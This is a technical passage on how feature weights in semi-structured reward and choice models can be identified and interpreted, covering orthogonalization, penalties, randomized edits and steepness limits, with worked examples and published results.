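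When the network received variables such as ticket type and who paid, the weight on holding an annual rail pass fell from 1.54 to 0.21 and was no longer significantly different from zero. Sifringer and colleagues found no worrying correlations between the network's inputs and the interpretable ones, and suggested that the original effect came from the ordinary logit's poor fit. But ticket type is a category stored as an integer, and a correlation coefficient can miss even an exact relation between that code and pass ownership. The network may therefore have absorbed the effect of the pass. Testing how well its inputs predict pass ownership would show how plausible this is.

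Overlap is much harder to avoid with images. *Images in Discrete Choice Modeling* (Sifringer and Alahi, 2023) uses answers to the Moral Machine, an online survey in which people choose whom a car with failed brakes should hit. The features count the characters of each kind, such as girls, old men and dogs, and the residual is a network that receives a picture of the scene. A separate network could recover the features from the pictures with 100% accuracy, so the features had no variation left once the picture was given.

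Sifringer and Alahi imitated an incomplete feature list by removing the count of men from the table but leaving men in the pictures. They divided each weight by the weight on girls and summed how far these ratios were from those of a logit with the complete table. The total was 4.25 for a logit without the count of men and 2.87 after adding the image network. Two redesigned networks, meant to separate the pictures' new information from what the table already covered, gave totals of 3.40 and 2.58. The total fell to 0.18 when they instead edited the pictures, erasing everything the table already covered and filling in the background. The ratio for old men was 0.31 with the complete table, 0.06 with the raw pictures and 0.29 with the edited ones. Accuracy on the choices was 79.4% with the raw pictures and 78.3% with the edited ones, so choosing the model by accuracy would have given the wrong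 weights.

This is strong evidence for keeping the features out of the residual's inputs rather than relying on training to separate their effects from the residual's. However, the setting was unusually favourable because Sifringer and Alahi had built the pictures from the table and knew exactly which pixels to erase. Nobody can erase an answer's length from its text in the same way, so text models whose residual takes the whole answer as input need other remedies.

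### What the restriction leaves out

Han, Zegras and colleagues (2020), in *A Neural-embedded Choice Model*, object that the Learning Multinomial Logit does not let the features have nonlinear effects beyond those the analyst specifies or interact with the network's inputs, and that the division of variables between the features and the network is arbitrary.

A curved effect can distort the residual even if the weight looks reasonable. In the earlier example where raters like length up to a point, the reward is r = 0.5a − 0.3a² + z, with e symmetric. With a residual in z alone, length still gets a weight of 0.5, its average slope. But the network also fits the average of −0.3a² at each level of coverage, so the residual becomes roughly z − 0.19z² − 0.11. In a plot of this residual, extra coverage would seem to matter less and less as answers get fuller, although the raters' preference for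 coverage is linear.

The arbitrary split matters because it determines what is held fixed when interpreting the partial weight. In the Swissmetro data, moving six terms from the weighted sum to the network changed the weight on cost from −1.38 to −1.67. The two weights measure slightly different effects of cost, so neither is wrong as such.

Han and colleagues address the missing interactions by letting a network set the weights themselves as functions of Z, so that

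r = θ(Z)·φ + g(Z).

Here Z describes the traveller, and the weights can vary with Z because a richer person may care less about cost. The earlier argument still works, but it now requires Cov(φ | Z) to be positive definite at almost every value of Z, whereas constant weights require only that its average over Z be positive definite. For example, if all answers with very full coverage have the same length, the data contain no information about the weight on length for those answers, and the network's value for it is extrapolation.

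Later work has mostly kept the separation and made the weighted part more flexible. *Functional effects models* (Salvadé and Hillel, 2025) treats the Learning Multinomial Logit as the special case in which only the intercept depends on the traveller. On held-out Swissmetro choices, the average loss was 0.779 for that case and 0.670 when the network also set the slopes. On London travel data the gain was smaller, from 0.705 to 0.691. The interactions that the original model leaves out therefore seem to be real, at least among Swiss travellers. In a simulation with 100,000 choices, the model with a network intercept recovered the true linear weights, but Salvadé and Hillel drew the features independently of the network's inputs, which is the easiest case for recovery.

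*A unified interpretable choice modelling framework with non-linear utility functions* (Salvadé and Hillel, 2026) allows for nonlinear effects by replacing each constant weight with a curve that depends only on its own feature. The curves are piecewise polynomials, up to cubic, so a reader can plot each effect or write it as a formula. Across two travel datasets, these models had a lower test loss than models with constant weights in 35 of 36 comparisons. However, identifying a curve requires stronger conditions on the data than identifying a constant weight. For example, if Z records whether an answer exceeds 300 words, the data can't determine how much of a jump in the reward at 300 words belongs to the length curve and how much to the residual, though a constant weight on length would still be identifiable.

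Other models include the features in the residual's inputs. *ResLogit*, by Wong and Farooq (2019), adds a residual network that depends on the attributes of all the options, to capture how the presence of one option affects another. Villarraga and Daziano (2025), in *Bayesian Deep Learning for Discrete Choice*, warn that the network in such a model may overshadow the linear part. The network in their model also receives the features, but they calculate a feature's effect from the derivative of the whole utility, including the network. Absorption does not change this derivative, which in the worked example is w + (0.5 − w) = 0.5 for every w. Estimating the derivative still requires conditional variation, because if coverage determined length exactly, no data would show what happens when length changes and coverage does not. The analyst also gets a separate slope for each response instead of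 a single number to audit.

### Creating variation with randomised edits

When the check finds little conditional variation, it takes a lot more of the same data to help, and if there is no variation, more of the same data won't help at all. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) give the example of work-related prompts that nearly always lead to formal answers. They note that strongly correlated properties of text take large amounts of data to separate and that perfectly correlated ones cannot be separated, and they recommend targeted interventions.

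One such intervention is to take an answer, change a single attribute by a randomly chosen amount, and ask raters to compare the two versions. If the edit changes length and leaves Z alone, then g(Z) − g(Z′) = 0 and the residual drops out of the comparison:

log[p/(1 − p)] = θ·Δa.

Suppose raters prefer the version that is one unit longer 62% of the time. The weight on length is then the log-odds of that preference, about 0.5, and estimating it doesn't require a model of coverage. This works even if length and coverage are perfectly correlated in ordinary answers.

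Edits can also be mixed into ordinary comparisons. In the worked example, adding a random change in length with variance 0.36 doubles the conditional variance to 0.72 and halves the sampling variance of the weight. If the residual receives the edited text, it can compute the new length and absorb its effect as before. If it receives the original text instead, it can absorb the effect of the original length but not of the random change, so the weight is identifiable.

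Random assignment removes another problem that Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe. Medical experts ask more specialised questions, receive more technical answers and like them more, so the raters who see such answers differ from those who don't. If the answers to edit are chosen at random, the edit has no systematic connection with the rater.

It is hard to change only one thing about an answer. Someone who lengthens an answer by restating its points also makes it repetitive, so the resulting weight measures the effect of padding, which may be quite different from the effect of a more leisurely explanation. Holding Z fixed also excludes any effect that works through Z. Yun, Lee and colleagues (2026) make this point about income in *Neural-Bayesian Structure Learning for Discrete Choice Modeling*. Income affects travel partly by changing whether people own a car, and a simulation that raises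 income but keeps car ownership fixed misses that part. Raters may also be less careful with two nearly identical answers than with ordinary pairs. Their rationality coefficient β would then be lower, and the weight from the edits would be too small to combine directly with weights estimated from the other comparisons.

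## Making the residual orthogonal to the features

When the residual takes the whole answer as input, orthogonalization can restrict the residual's output instead of its inputs. It removes the part of the output that a weighted sum of the features could produce, so that only the feature weights account for that part of the reward.

Write the features of n responses as a matrix Φ, with one row per response, one column per feature and a column of ones for the intercept. Let g be the vector of the network's n outputs. Least-squares regression splits g into two parts:

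g = Pg + (I − P)g, where P = Φ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹Φᵀ.

The first part, Pg, is the weighted sum of the features that comes closest to g. The second part, (I − P)g, is orthogonal to the features, so Φᵀ(I − P)g = 0. Across these n responses, it averages zero and is uncorrelated with every feature. It can still contain curves and interactions, with any linear trend removed.

If the model keeps only the second part as its residual, the weights are unique. Suppose that Φθ + g = Φθ′ + g′ and that both residuals are orthogonal to the features. Multiplying by Φᵀ removes the residuals and leaves ΦᵀΦθ = ΦᵀΦθ′, so θ = θ′ unless some feature is an exact linear combination of the others. This argument needs no conditional variation. The weight on length is unique even when the residual's inputs determine length exactly, which makes the method attractive for text and images. (Neyman orthogonality, despite the name,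 is something else: a property of an estimating equation that limits the damage from errors in the residual.)

### Projecting during training

Rügamer and colleagues add the projection to the model as an "orthogonalization cell" just before the network's last layer. If U is the matrix of inputs to that layer, with one row per response, the cell replaces U with (I − P)U, and the last layer takes a weighted sum of the projected columns. The last layer has to be linear, because a nonlinear function of the projected columns could correlate with the features again. In the *deepregression* demonstration, the true weight was 2, and the estimate was 0.907 in the unconstrained fit and 2.002 with the cell.

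Rügamer and colleagues also simulated datasets of 1,500 observations in which ten features had linear effects, curved effects and a joint interaction. The true linear weights ranged from 0.2 to 2. The root mean squared error of the estimates rose from 0.01 to 0.17 to 1.27 as the standard deviation of the noise rose from 0.1 to 1 to 10. For yes-or-no outcomes, the closest case to preference choices, the error was 0.69, which is more than three times the smallest weight, although they consider it reasonably small.

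Rügamer later described several faults in this version. The projection does not reduce what the model can represent as long as there are more observations than features, but the cell projects within each batch, which causes problems when batches are small. When a batch has fewer rows than features, a weighted sum of the features can reproduce any set of outputs exactly, so the projection removes everything the network produces and the residual learns nothing. This can easily happen. The settings that *findr* searches over include batches of 32, and one of its datasets has 51 features.

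The same answer can also receive different scores in different batches, because its projected residual depends on the features and outputs of all the other answers in the batch. An answer scored alone gets no residual. Rügamer shows, for one feature and one network output, that the variance of the error from this batch dependence shrinks in proportion to one over the batch size. Switching the projection off after training removes the error, and in simulations this always gave the best predictions. Training with the projection still took more iterations than unconstrained training, and the number of extra iterations grew roughly linearly with the number of features.

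### Post-hoc orthogonalization

Rügamer's alternative is to train without any constraint and project once at the end.

1. Fit the weights θ̂ and the network together.
2. Run the trained network on the dataset and record its outputs g.
3. Regress these outputs on the features, which gives the coefficients α = (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹Φᵀg.
4. Add the coefficients to the weights, θ̃ = θ̂ + α, and subtract the fitted part from the residual, g̃ = g − Φα.

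The predictions stay the same, because the added and subtracted terms cancel:

Φθ̃ + g̃ = Φθ̂ + Φα + g − Φα = Φθ̂ + g.

The regression needs only ΦᵀΦ and Φᵀg. Both are sums over responses, so they can be accumulated batch by batch and still give the exact full-dataset solution. To score a new response with features φ, the analyst keeps α fixed and subtracts α·φ from the network's output, so the score does not depend on which other responses are being scored. With more features than responses, the regression still fits the whole residual exactly on the training data, but this no longer harms the predictions.

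Both kinds of projection recovered the weights well in the simulation where an unconstrained network usually left weight errors above 1.5, though the version applied during training did worse in some settings. Rügamer drew the features from standard normal distributions, apparently independently, so the simulation tests whether projection undoes absorption but not what happens when a feature correlates with something else the residual has learned.

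Rügamer compared predictions on six public datasets, using models whose readable part had a curve for each feature. The table gives the mean squared error on held-out data, with ranges covering four network designs.

| Dataset | Readable part alone | Network alone | Projected during training | Projected afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airfoil | 120 | 3.3–23 | 110 | 3.4–14 |
| Concrete | 7.1 | 5.0–7.5 | 7.2 | 4.9–7.6 |
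| Diabetes | 140 | 58–68 | 120–130 | 57–67 |
| Energy | 3.4 | 3.2–4.9 | 3.4 | 3.3–3.4 |
| Forest fires | 1.5 | 1.4–1.6 | 1.5 | 1.5–1.7 |
| Yacht | 3.0 | 2.0–5.0 | 2.9 | 1.9–2.8 |

On the airfoil data, projecting during training left the network contributing almost nothing. Part of the reason may be that each curve takes up several columns of Φ, so it takes fewer curves for Φ to have as many columns as a batch has rows. The readable part helped the weaker networks. With one hidden layer of 200 units, the error on the airfoil data was 14 for the combined model and 22 for the network alone. With two such layers, the errors were 3.4 and 3.3, respectively.

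Analysts usually fit curves in the readable part with a penalty on wiggliness. If the regression in step 3 had no penalty, it would move too much of the residual into those curves. Rügamer applies the same penalty in the regression, which improved the estimated curves in some simulations.

### What the corrected weight measures

Substituting the formula for α into step 4 gives

θ̃ = θ̂ + (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹Φᵀg = (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹Φᵀ(Φθ̂ + g) = (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹Φᵀr̂,

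where r̂ = Φθ̂ + g is the vector of fitted rewards. The corrected weights are therefore the coefficients from regressing the whole fitted reward on the features, which makes them projection weights. The original weights θ̂ matter only through the predictions, so two training runs that end with the same predictions get the same corrected weights. The model doesn't even need a weighted sum. Anyone can take the scores of a reward model that is purely a neural network, regress them on named features, and obtain weights with exactly the same meaning.

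In the worked example, length is a = 0.8z + e, coverage is z, and the reward is r = 0.5a + z. Any weight on length allowed a perfect fit when the network received both variables. Post-hoc orthogonalization brings all of these fits to the same place:

| Weight after training | Residual after training | Slope of residual on length | Corrected weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | z | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| 1.3 | z − 0.8a | 0 | 1.3 |
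| 0 | z + 0.5a | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| −2 | z + 2.5a | 3.3 | 1.3 |

In the first row, training happened to reach the partial weight of 0.5 for length, and the correction raised it to 1.3. The length weight now includes the effect of the coverage that length predicts. The residual keeps only z − 0.8a, the coverage beyond what length predicts.

The corrected weight can even have the wrong sign. If the reward were −0.5a + z, padding would always lower the reward, but that weight would be −0.5 + 0.8 = 0.3.

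Rügamer and colleagues apply their cell only to networks that share inputs with the weighted sum. In the example, a network that receives only coverage bypasses the cell, and the fitted weight on length is 0.5. If the network also receives length, the cell is applied and the weight becomes 1.3, although the data and the best predictions are the same. Interpreting the weights therefore requires knowing the network's inputs.

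With several features, the regression adjusts each weight for the other features. Adding a measure of coverage as a feature would bring the weight on length back to 0.5. But this adjustment is linear, so it would be incomplete if coverage affected the reward nonlinearly, and it doesn't adjust for properties that only the network picks up.

### Why the weight changes with the data

Like any projection weight, a corrected weight depends on the data used to compute it. In the earlier example, a weaker link between length and coverage lowered the projection weight from 1.3 to 0.7. Training a chatbot on the reward can weaken that link. If the chatbot starts padding its answers by random amounts, length varies more but its covariance with coverage stays the same. Repeating steps 2 to 4 on the new answers then gives a smaller weight for the same reward model.

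The weight of 1.3 correctly described the original answers, but the chatbot no longer writes answers like those. *findr* similarly warns that orthogonality does not show that the weights are stable when the data distribution shifts. Reports of a corrected weight should therefore name the dataset used for the projection, and anyone comparing two reward models should compute both sets of weights on the same answers.

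### Projecting differences within pairs

Rügamer's algorithm assumes one measured outcome per row. In preference data, a row should be a pair. Let D be the matrix of feature differences Δφ, with one row per pair and no column of ones, and let d be the vector of differences Δg in the network's output. The coefficients are then

α = (DᵀD)⁻¹Dᵀd,

and the correction adds α to the weights and subtracts α·φ from the residual of every response. All scores, and so all choice probabilities, stay the same. Leaving out the column of ones makes the result independent of which response comes first in a pair, because swapping the two reverses the signs of both Δφ and Δg.

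Projecting single responses would bring in variation between prompts, and comparisons contain no information about how rewards differ between prompts. Suppose an answer's length is a = m + s, where m is the typical length for its prompt and s is the answer's deviation from it, and that m and s are uncorrelated with equal variances. Suppose also that the fitted reward is 0.5a + km. The term km depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in every comparison, and the comparisons don't determine k. Regressing single scores on length gives a weight of 0.5 + k/2, which is 1 if k = 1 and 0 if k = −1, although the two models predict the same choices. The projection was supposed to remove this kind of arbitrariness. If we instead use differences between responses to the same prompt, m cancels from both the length and the reward, and the weight is 0.5 for every k.

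If each prompt has several responses, an analyst can instead subtract the prompt's average from the features and from the network's outputs before the regression. When all prompts have the same number of responses, this gives the same weights as using every pair of responses to each prompt.

The weights still depend on which pairs go into D. In the worked example, independently drawn pairs give a weight of 1.3 again, because taking differences doubles both the covariance and the variance. Pairs matched on coverage would give 0.5.

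### Comparison with a fit that has no residual

Corrected weights can be checked against those of a model with the same features and no network. With squared error, the two sets should agree if the combined model's prediction errors are uncorrelated with the features. *LiD-GLM* (Splittgerber, Koenen et al., 2026) reports such a comparison for a fuel-economy model of 385 cars, using an adapted post-hoc orthogonalization and a network with a limit on how steeply it can change. An increase of one standard deviation in horsepower lowers the predicted miles per gallon by 3.29 in the plain linear model and by 2.49 in the corrected one. For the number of cylinders, the figures are 2.46 and 3.0. Since both models minimise squared error, the gaps must come from errors that still correlate with the features, presumably because training stopped early and a fifth of the cars were held out for validation.

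For choices, the two sets of weights differ even when the combined model is perfect. A logistic fit on the features alone chooses θ so that

Σ Δφ (σ(θ·Δφ) − p) = 0,

where p is the probability of choosing the first response and the sum runs over pairs. The projection instead solves

Σ Δφ (θ·Δφ − Δr̂) = 0.

The first equation matches probabilities and the second matches log-odds, and the log-odds of an average probability generally differ from the average of the log-odds. In the worked example, when one answer is a unit longer than the other, the difference in reward averages 1.3 with a standard deviation of about 0.85. As a rough approximation, if half of these pairs had a difference of 2.15 and the other half 0.45, people would choose the longer answer 90% of the time in the first half and 61% in the second, or about 75% overall. The log-odds of 75% are 1.1, which is less than the average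 difference of 1.3. The same shrinkage gave the Bradley–Terry fit on length alone a weight of roughly 1.15. A corrected weight somewhat larger than the features-only weight is therefore not a sign that the correction failed.

Because the projection works in log-odds, an overconfident network can distort the corrected weights. Log-odds of 5 and 8 correspond to probabilities of 99.3% and 99.97%, which are too close to distinguish with any realistic number of ratings, but the projection treats them as differing by three units of reward. Repeating the projection without the near-certain pairs would show how much those pairs affect the weights.

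### Uses in biomechanics and credit scoring

*A Functional Extension of Semi-Structured Networks* predicts the forces that turn a person's joints during walking from movement signals. Each weight is a surface showing how much a signal at one moment of the stride affects the predicted force at another. On 21,787 recordings, the combined model scored 0.955 on a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction, compared with 0.923 for the network alone and 0.872 for the readable part alone. Before the correction, however, the combined model's surfaces for a motion sensor on the shin were nearly blank because the network had captured almost all of the linear effect, so someone inspecting them would have concluded that the sensor hardly mattered. After the correction, the surfaces showed distinct patterns, such as a negative effect of high early readings on one of the hip forces in the first half of the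 stride.

Lenders have a more direct interest in the weights because they must be able to explain their decisions. *Semi-structured multi-state delinquency model for mortgage default* (Medina-Olivares, Lessmann and colleagues, 2026) uses the projection in a model of missed mortgage payments, and *findr* applies it to the log-odds that a borrower defaults. *findr* can also penalize differences in scores between age groups, but the figures below come from models without that penalty.

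On six of eight public datasets, *findr* predicted about as well as ordinary logistic regression. The other two had strong nonlinear effects. The measure is the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter. On Taiwanese credit card data, this was 72% for logistic regression, 78% for a neural network and 77% for *findr*. On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, the figures were 67%, 86% and 85%.

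Orthogonality makes the variances of the two parts add up to the total variance, so *findr* can report the share of variation in log-odds that comes from the weighted sum. The share ranged from 40% on Give Me Some Credit to 98% on the dataset closest to linear. A high share means that the features predict the score well, but the weights may still not be partial weights. In the worked example, length accounts for 1.69 of the reward's total variance of 2.05, or 82%, and its corrected weight is still 2.6 times the effect of padding.

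Another diagnostic in *findr* comes closer to the question about padding. It changes one feature in the direction that should raise the risk according to the feature's weight, and counts how often the full model's predicted risk falls instead. In the version of the worked example where padding lowers the reward but length has a weight of 0.3, such a reversal would happen for every answer. On the Taiwanese data, it happened for 9% of clients for the best feature and 47% for the worst, so the sign of the worst feature's weight predicted the direction of the model's response only slightly better than chance.

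*findr* also checks how often the weighted sum alone gives a different decision from the full model, with a cut-off at a 50% risk of default. On a British dataset the two never disagreed, probably because only 4% of the borrowers defaulted and both versions put almost everyone below the cut-off. For the worst feature in the same dataset, the full model still contradicted the sign of the weight for 43% of applicants.

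## Limiting the residual by penalties, bounds and starting points

Orthogonalization removes the linear part of the residual completely. Many models limit the residual less strictly, with a penalty on its size, a cap on the network's output or slope, or a starting point where the interpretable weights already fit reasonably well. Engineers often add these to prevent overfitting, without considering the interpretable weights, but each one also affects how training divides the reward between those weights and the residual.

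### The smallest residual

In the worked example, length is a = 0.8z + e, where coverage z has variance 1 and e has variance 0.36, and the reward is r = 0.5a + z. Suppose the network receives both a and z, and training minimises the squared error plus a penalty on the residual's squared output:

E[(r − wa − g)²] + λE[g²].

For a given weight w, the remainder left for the network to fit is h = r − wa. Its best output is h/(1 + λ), which gives a loss, including the penalty, of λh²/(1 + λ) for each answer. The best w therefore minimises E[(r − wa)²]. This is the definition of the projection weight, so w = 1.3 for every positive λ. Even a tiny penalty selects this weight, and increasing the penalty only makes the predictions worse. At λ = 1, for instance, the residual supplies half of what length leaves unexplained.

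*Augmenting Physical Models with Deep Networks for Complex Dynamics Forecasting* (Yin, Le Guen et al., 2020) proves a general version of this result. The method adds a network to an incomplete physical model and finds the smallest network term with which the combined model fits the data exactly. If every function has a unique closest point in the set of possible physical models, the split between the physical part and the network is unique, and the physical part is the projection of the whole function onto that set. Weighted sums of a fixed list of features meet this condition when distance is measured by average squared difference. To approximate the exact fit, the method gradually increases the importance of prediction error relative to the penalty during training.

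They present the method as a way to recover the proper physical parameters. A projection does this only if the missing part of the physics is uncorrelated with the part in the model. In one of their simulations, the model of a swinging pendulum includes gravity but not friction. Friction depends on the pendulum's speed, and gravity's pull depends on its angle. Over a full swing the two are almost uncorrelated, so the projection comes close to the true parameter. But length and coverage are strongly correlated, so the same method gives 1.3 for a feature whose partial weight is 0.5.

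Penalizing the whole residual also penalizes the part of it that the features cannot represent. *Learning for Precision Motion of an Interventional X-ray System* (2023) penalizes only the part of the network's output that the physical model could have produced. In the worked example, w = 1.3 and g = z − 0.8a then fit perfectly and incur no penalty. The weight is the same as before, but the penalty no longer makes the predictions less accurate.

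When the data are choices instead of scores, the estimated weight on length depends on the strength of the penalty. A very small penalty still gives 1.3, because the model matches the log-odds with the smallest residual that can do so. A very large penalty removes the residual, which leaves the Bradley–Terry fit on length alone, with a weight of roughly 1.15.

The penalty also correctly bases the weight only on differences between answers to the same prompt, as projecting differences within pairs does. Adding any function of the prompt to the residual doesn't change the comparisons, so the penalty selects the smallest of these equivalent residuals, which averages zero within each prompt.

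### When the penalty biases a weight that was already identifiable

Now give the network only coverage, so that the data identify the partial weight of 0.5 without any penalty. The best residual has the form g = cz, and since z has variance 1, the penalty is λc². Minimising over both w and c gives

c = 0.36/(0.36 + λ) and w = 0.5 + 0.8λ/(0.36 + λ).

The penalty shrinks the residual's share of the coverage effect, and the length term accounts for part of what is missing. The weight on length is 0.58 at λ = 0.04 and 0.9 at λ = 0.36, and it approaches 1.3 as λ grows. At λ = 0.04 the weight is 16% too high, but the mean squared error of the predictions rises by only 0.004, which someone tuning λ for accuracy would hardly notice.

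The 0.36 in these formulas is the variance in coverage that length does not predict. It equals the variance in length that coverage does not predict only because both variables have variance 1. A stronger correlation makes the same penalty more harmful. If the correlation were 0.95 instead of 0.8, λ = 0.04 would give a weight of 0.78.

Statisticians know this problem from studies of medical treatments and policies, where the treatment corresponds to length and a long list of background variables corresponds to coverage. *Regularization and confounding in linear regression for treatment effect estimation* (2016) calls it "regularization-induced confounding". Analysts shrink the coefficients of the background variables because there are so many of them, and the estimated treatment effect then absorbs some of those variables' influence. Leaving the treatment unpenalized does not help. *Bayesian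 Double Machine Learning for Causal Inference* (2025) analyses that case, which matches the formula above, and concludes that no choice of shrinkage is likely to work well. *Bayesian regression tree models for causal inference* (2017) extends the concern to flexible functions and warns that assumptions about the function can substantially influence the estimated effect at realistic sample sizes.

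More data reduces the bias only if the penalty does not grow with the dataset. Suppose the training objective is the sum of squared errors plus 4c². With 100 answers, λ is 0.04 and the bias is 0.08, and with 10,000 answers the bias is below 0.001. But if the objective averages the errors and keeps λ at 0.04, as training code often does, the bias stays at 0.08 however many answers there are. Estimators designed to cancel errors in the residual can remove most of this bias.

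### Other penalties choose other weights

Penalties on a network's parameters are more common than penalties on its output. The simplest network that receives both variables, g = c₁a + c₂z, illustrates which solution these penalties select. A perfect fit requires c₂ = 1 and w + c₁ = 0.5, so anything that selects one split of the 0.5 between w and c₁ determines the weight w.

| What breaks the tie | Weight on length |
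|---|---|
| Small penalty on the residual's squared output | 1.3 |
| Small penalty on c₁² + c₂² | 0.5 |
| The same penalty, with z − 0.8a as the second input instead of z | 1.3 |
| Small penalty on w² + c₁² + c₂² | 0.25 |
| No penalty, gradient descent from zero | 0.25 |
| No penalty, gradient descent from the fit on length alone | 0.9 |

All six fits make essentially the same predictions. The fits in the second and third rows use the same penalty and the same information, since anyone who knows a can convert z into z − 0.8a and back. The weight that a penalty on parameters favours therefore depends on how the engineer coded the inputs. In a deep network the parameters have no such simple relation to the inputs, so nobody can work out in advance which weight the penalty will favour.

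The last two rows assume equal step sizes for all the coefficients. Because w and c₁ both multiply length, they have the same error signal and so always move by the same amount. If both start at zero, each ends at 0.25, half of the total of 0.5. If training starts from the length-only fit, with w = 1.3 and the residual at zero, the total has to fall by 0.8, so each falls by 0.4, and w ends at 0.9 and c₁ at −0.4.

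Stopping training early gives other values for the weight. When w starts at zero, it first rises to about 0.41, because length picks up some of the effect of coverage before c₂ has adjusted, and then falls to 0.25. When w starts at the length-only fit, it falls gradually from 1.3 to 0.9. Taking smaller steps for w keeps it closer to its starting value. With steps a twentieth as large as those for the network, it would end at 1.26 instead of 0.9.

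*PE-MHL* (2026) uses a penalty to control this movement. It describes the two parts of a hybrid model trained only on prediction error as acting like inverses of each other. It therefore fits the interpretable part alone, then adds the network and penalizes the squared distance of the interpretable parameters from their first fit. This penalty favors the first fit whether or not it was right. In the worked example, the first fit gives a weight of 1.3. A network that receives both variables can complete the fit without moving the weight, so the weight stays at 1.3. If the network receives only coverage, the data pull the weight towards 0.5 and the penalty pulls it towards 1.3, and the result is again 0.5 + 0.8λ/(0.36 + λ).

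### Small residuals and flat residuals

The same ambiguity has a long history in the calibration of computer models, where scientists tune a simulator's unknown constants to match experiments and add a discrepancy function for whatever the simulator gets wrong. Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001) proposed a widely used method that treats the discrepancy as a random smooth function, which in effect penalizes rough discrepancies. Tuo and Wu (2015), in *A theoretical framework for calibration in computer models*, point out that the constants are unidentifiable even if the true response is known exactly. They define the target as the values that minimize the average squared discrepancy, and prove that a simplified version of the Kennedy–O'Hagan method does not converge to those values.

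Tuo, Wang and Wu (2020) prove in *On the Improved Rates of Convergence for Matérn-type Kernel Ridge Regression* that, under certain conditions, the estimate converges to the constants that minimise a different norm, which measures a function's roughness as well as its size. The exact norm depends on the kind of random function the analyst assumed. *General Bayesian L2 calibration of mathematical models* (2021) notes that several researchers have criticised the method because it lets an assumption about smoothness help determine a physical constant.

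A simple roughness penalty shows how different the answer can be. Suppose we penalize the residual's average squared slope in both of its inputs instead of its squared output. Among the perfect fits, g = r − wa, so the penalty is

E[(∂r/∂a − w)²] + E[(∂r/∂z)²].

Only the first term depends on w, and the best w is the average of ∂r/∂a, the slope of the reward with respect to length with coverage held fixed. This average is 0.5 in the worked example. The flattest residual therefore gives a partial weight, rather than the projection weight given by the smallest residual. For the curved reward r = 0.5a − 0.3a² + z, the flattest residual also gives 0.5 when the average length is zero.

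This has the same weakness as the parameter penalty, although it appears to give partial weights even when the network receives the features. If the second input is z − 0.8a, coverage must rise with length to keep that input fixed, and the flattest residual gives a weight of 1.3. The data must also contain conditional variation in length. A network that reads raw text has no separate coverage input to hold fixed.

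### What hard limits guarantee

A limit on the residual usually doesn't select a single weight, but it can restrict how far apart equally good weights can be. Suppose the residual always stays between −B and B, and the feature ranges from −M to M. If two versions of the model give every answer the same reward, then

(w − w′)a = g′ − g.

The right-hand side is at most 2B in size. Taking an answer with a = M gives

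|w − w′| ≤ 2B/M.

With B = 1 and a standardized length that runs from −3 to 3, equally good weights can differ by at most 0.67. With comparison data, the residual can also shift by an amount that depends on the prompt, so the argument has to use differences between the two answers in a pair. If the largest difference in length within a pair is D, the bound is 4B/D. This equals the earlier bound when some pairs span the whole range, and is larger when both answers to a prompt tend to have similar lengths.

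A fitted model often narrows the range of possible weights further. For models of scores, an analyst can find which other weights would give the same scores while keeping the residual within its bounds. Suppose an answer has length 3 and a residual of 0.4, and residuals must stay between −1 and 1. Lowering the weight on length by more than 0.2 would require a residual above 1, and raising it by more than about 0.47 would require a residual below −1. The full interval contains the weights that keep the residual within bounds for every answer.

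The limit also has to be large enough to allow the values the residual needs to take. If coverage runs from −3 to 3, the residual z needs B = 3, and the general bound on the difference becomes 2, which is too loose to determine even the sign of a weight of 0.5.

Engineers can instead limit how steeply the residual changes. If it changes by at most L for each unit of the feature, with its other inputs fixed, then comparing two answers that differ only in that feature gives

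|w − w′| ≤ 2L.

The reward's total slope in the feature also lies between w − L and w + L, so if |w| > L, the total slope has the same sign as w. This slope bound is more useful to an auditor than the bound on outputs because it holds for every answer, including ones where the effect of length is curved.

In practice, the limit usually applies to the network's slope in all its inputs together, so it has two effects. The next table gives the weights that minimize squared error in the worked example. It assumes normally distributed variables and measures steepness as the length of the slope vector.

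| Limit on steepness | Best-fitting weight on length |
|---|---|
| 0 (no residual) | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 1.1 | anything from 0.04 to 0.96 |
| 1.5 | anything from −0.62 to 1.62 |

If the limit on the network's steepness is below 1, the network cannot represent the full effect of coverage, and the length weight picks up some of it. A limit of exactly 1 is the smallest that allows a perfect fit, and there the length weight equals the partial weight. Above 1, the fit stays perfect, but the extra steepness lets the network absorb part of the length effect. An analyst could look for the right limit by raising it until held-out accuracy stops improving, but this point would be hard to find with noisy data, and recoding coverage as z − 0.8a would still move the length weight to 1.3, as before.

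### LiD-GLM

LiD-GLM, which Splittgerber and colleagues applied to the fuel-economy data, combines a limit on steepness with a chosen starting point. Its network does not add a separate term to the score. It adjusts each feature before the weights apply:

score = θ₀ + Σ θᵢ(φᵢ + νᵢ(φ)),

where νᵢ is the network's adjustment to feature i. Training starts from the weights of an ordinary regression, with adjustments of zero, and the user sets an upper limit L on how steeply the adjustments can change.

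With a single feature, the slope of the score is θ times a number between 1 − L and 1 + L. A limit L below 1 guarantees that the weight has the right sign but can leave its size very uncertain. Two weights that give the same slope can differ by a factor of (1 + L)/(1 − L), which is 3 at L = 0.5 and 199 at L = 0.99, the limit Splittgerber and colleagues chose for their main model of the cars. An exact calculation after training showed that the trained network's actual value was only 0.52.

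The sign guarantee does not hold for several features, because a change in one feature can also alter the adjustments to the others. If two features have weights of 3 and 1 and L = 0.5, the adjustments can change the slope in either feature by up to 0.5 × √(3² + 1²) = 1.58, which is enough to reverse the effect of the second feature. Splittgerber and colleagues acknowledge that the score need not rise with a feature that has a positive weight if the model is to learn complex interactions.

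The LiD-GLM paper tested identifiability on simulated data with 1, 3 or 10 normally distributed features, 50 to 1,000 observations, and a purely linear outcome with noise. LiD-GLM recovered the weights with negligible error when it started from an ordinary regression. This is a weak test, as the paper partly acknowledges, because the regression had already found the right weights and left the network nothing to learn. LiD-GLM made significant errors when it started from random weights, especially with few features and little data, though these were smaller than the errors of a semi-structured network without the limit. Post-hoc orthogonalization generally reduced the errors of both. The features were apparently independent, as in Rügamer's simulation, so the test can't show whether the method would recover partial or projection weights when the two differ.

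Splittgerber and colleagues compared the weights from the 20 best models in each of several splits of the cars data. Even with the limit and the informed starting point, the weights varied considerably between models with different settings. Orthogonalization reduced this variation drastically, so Splittgerber and colleagues still include it as a final step.

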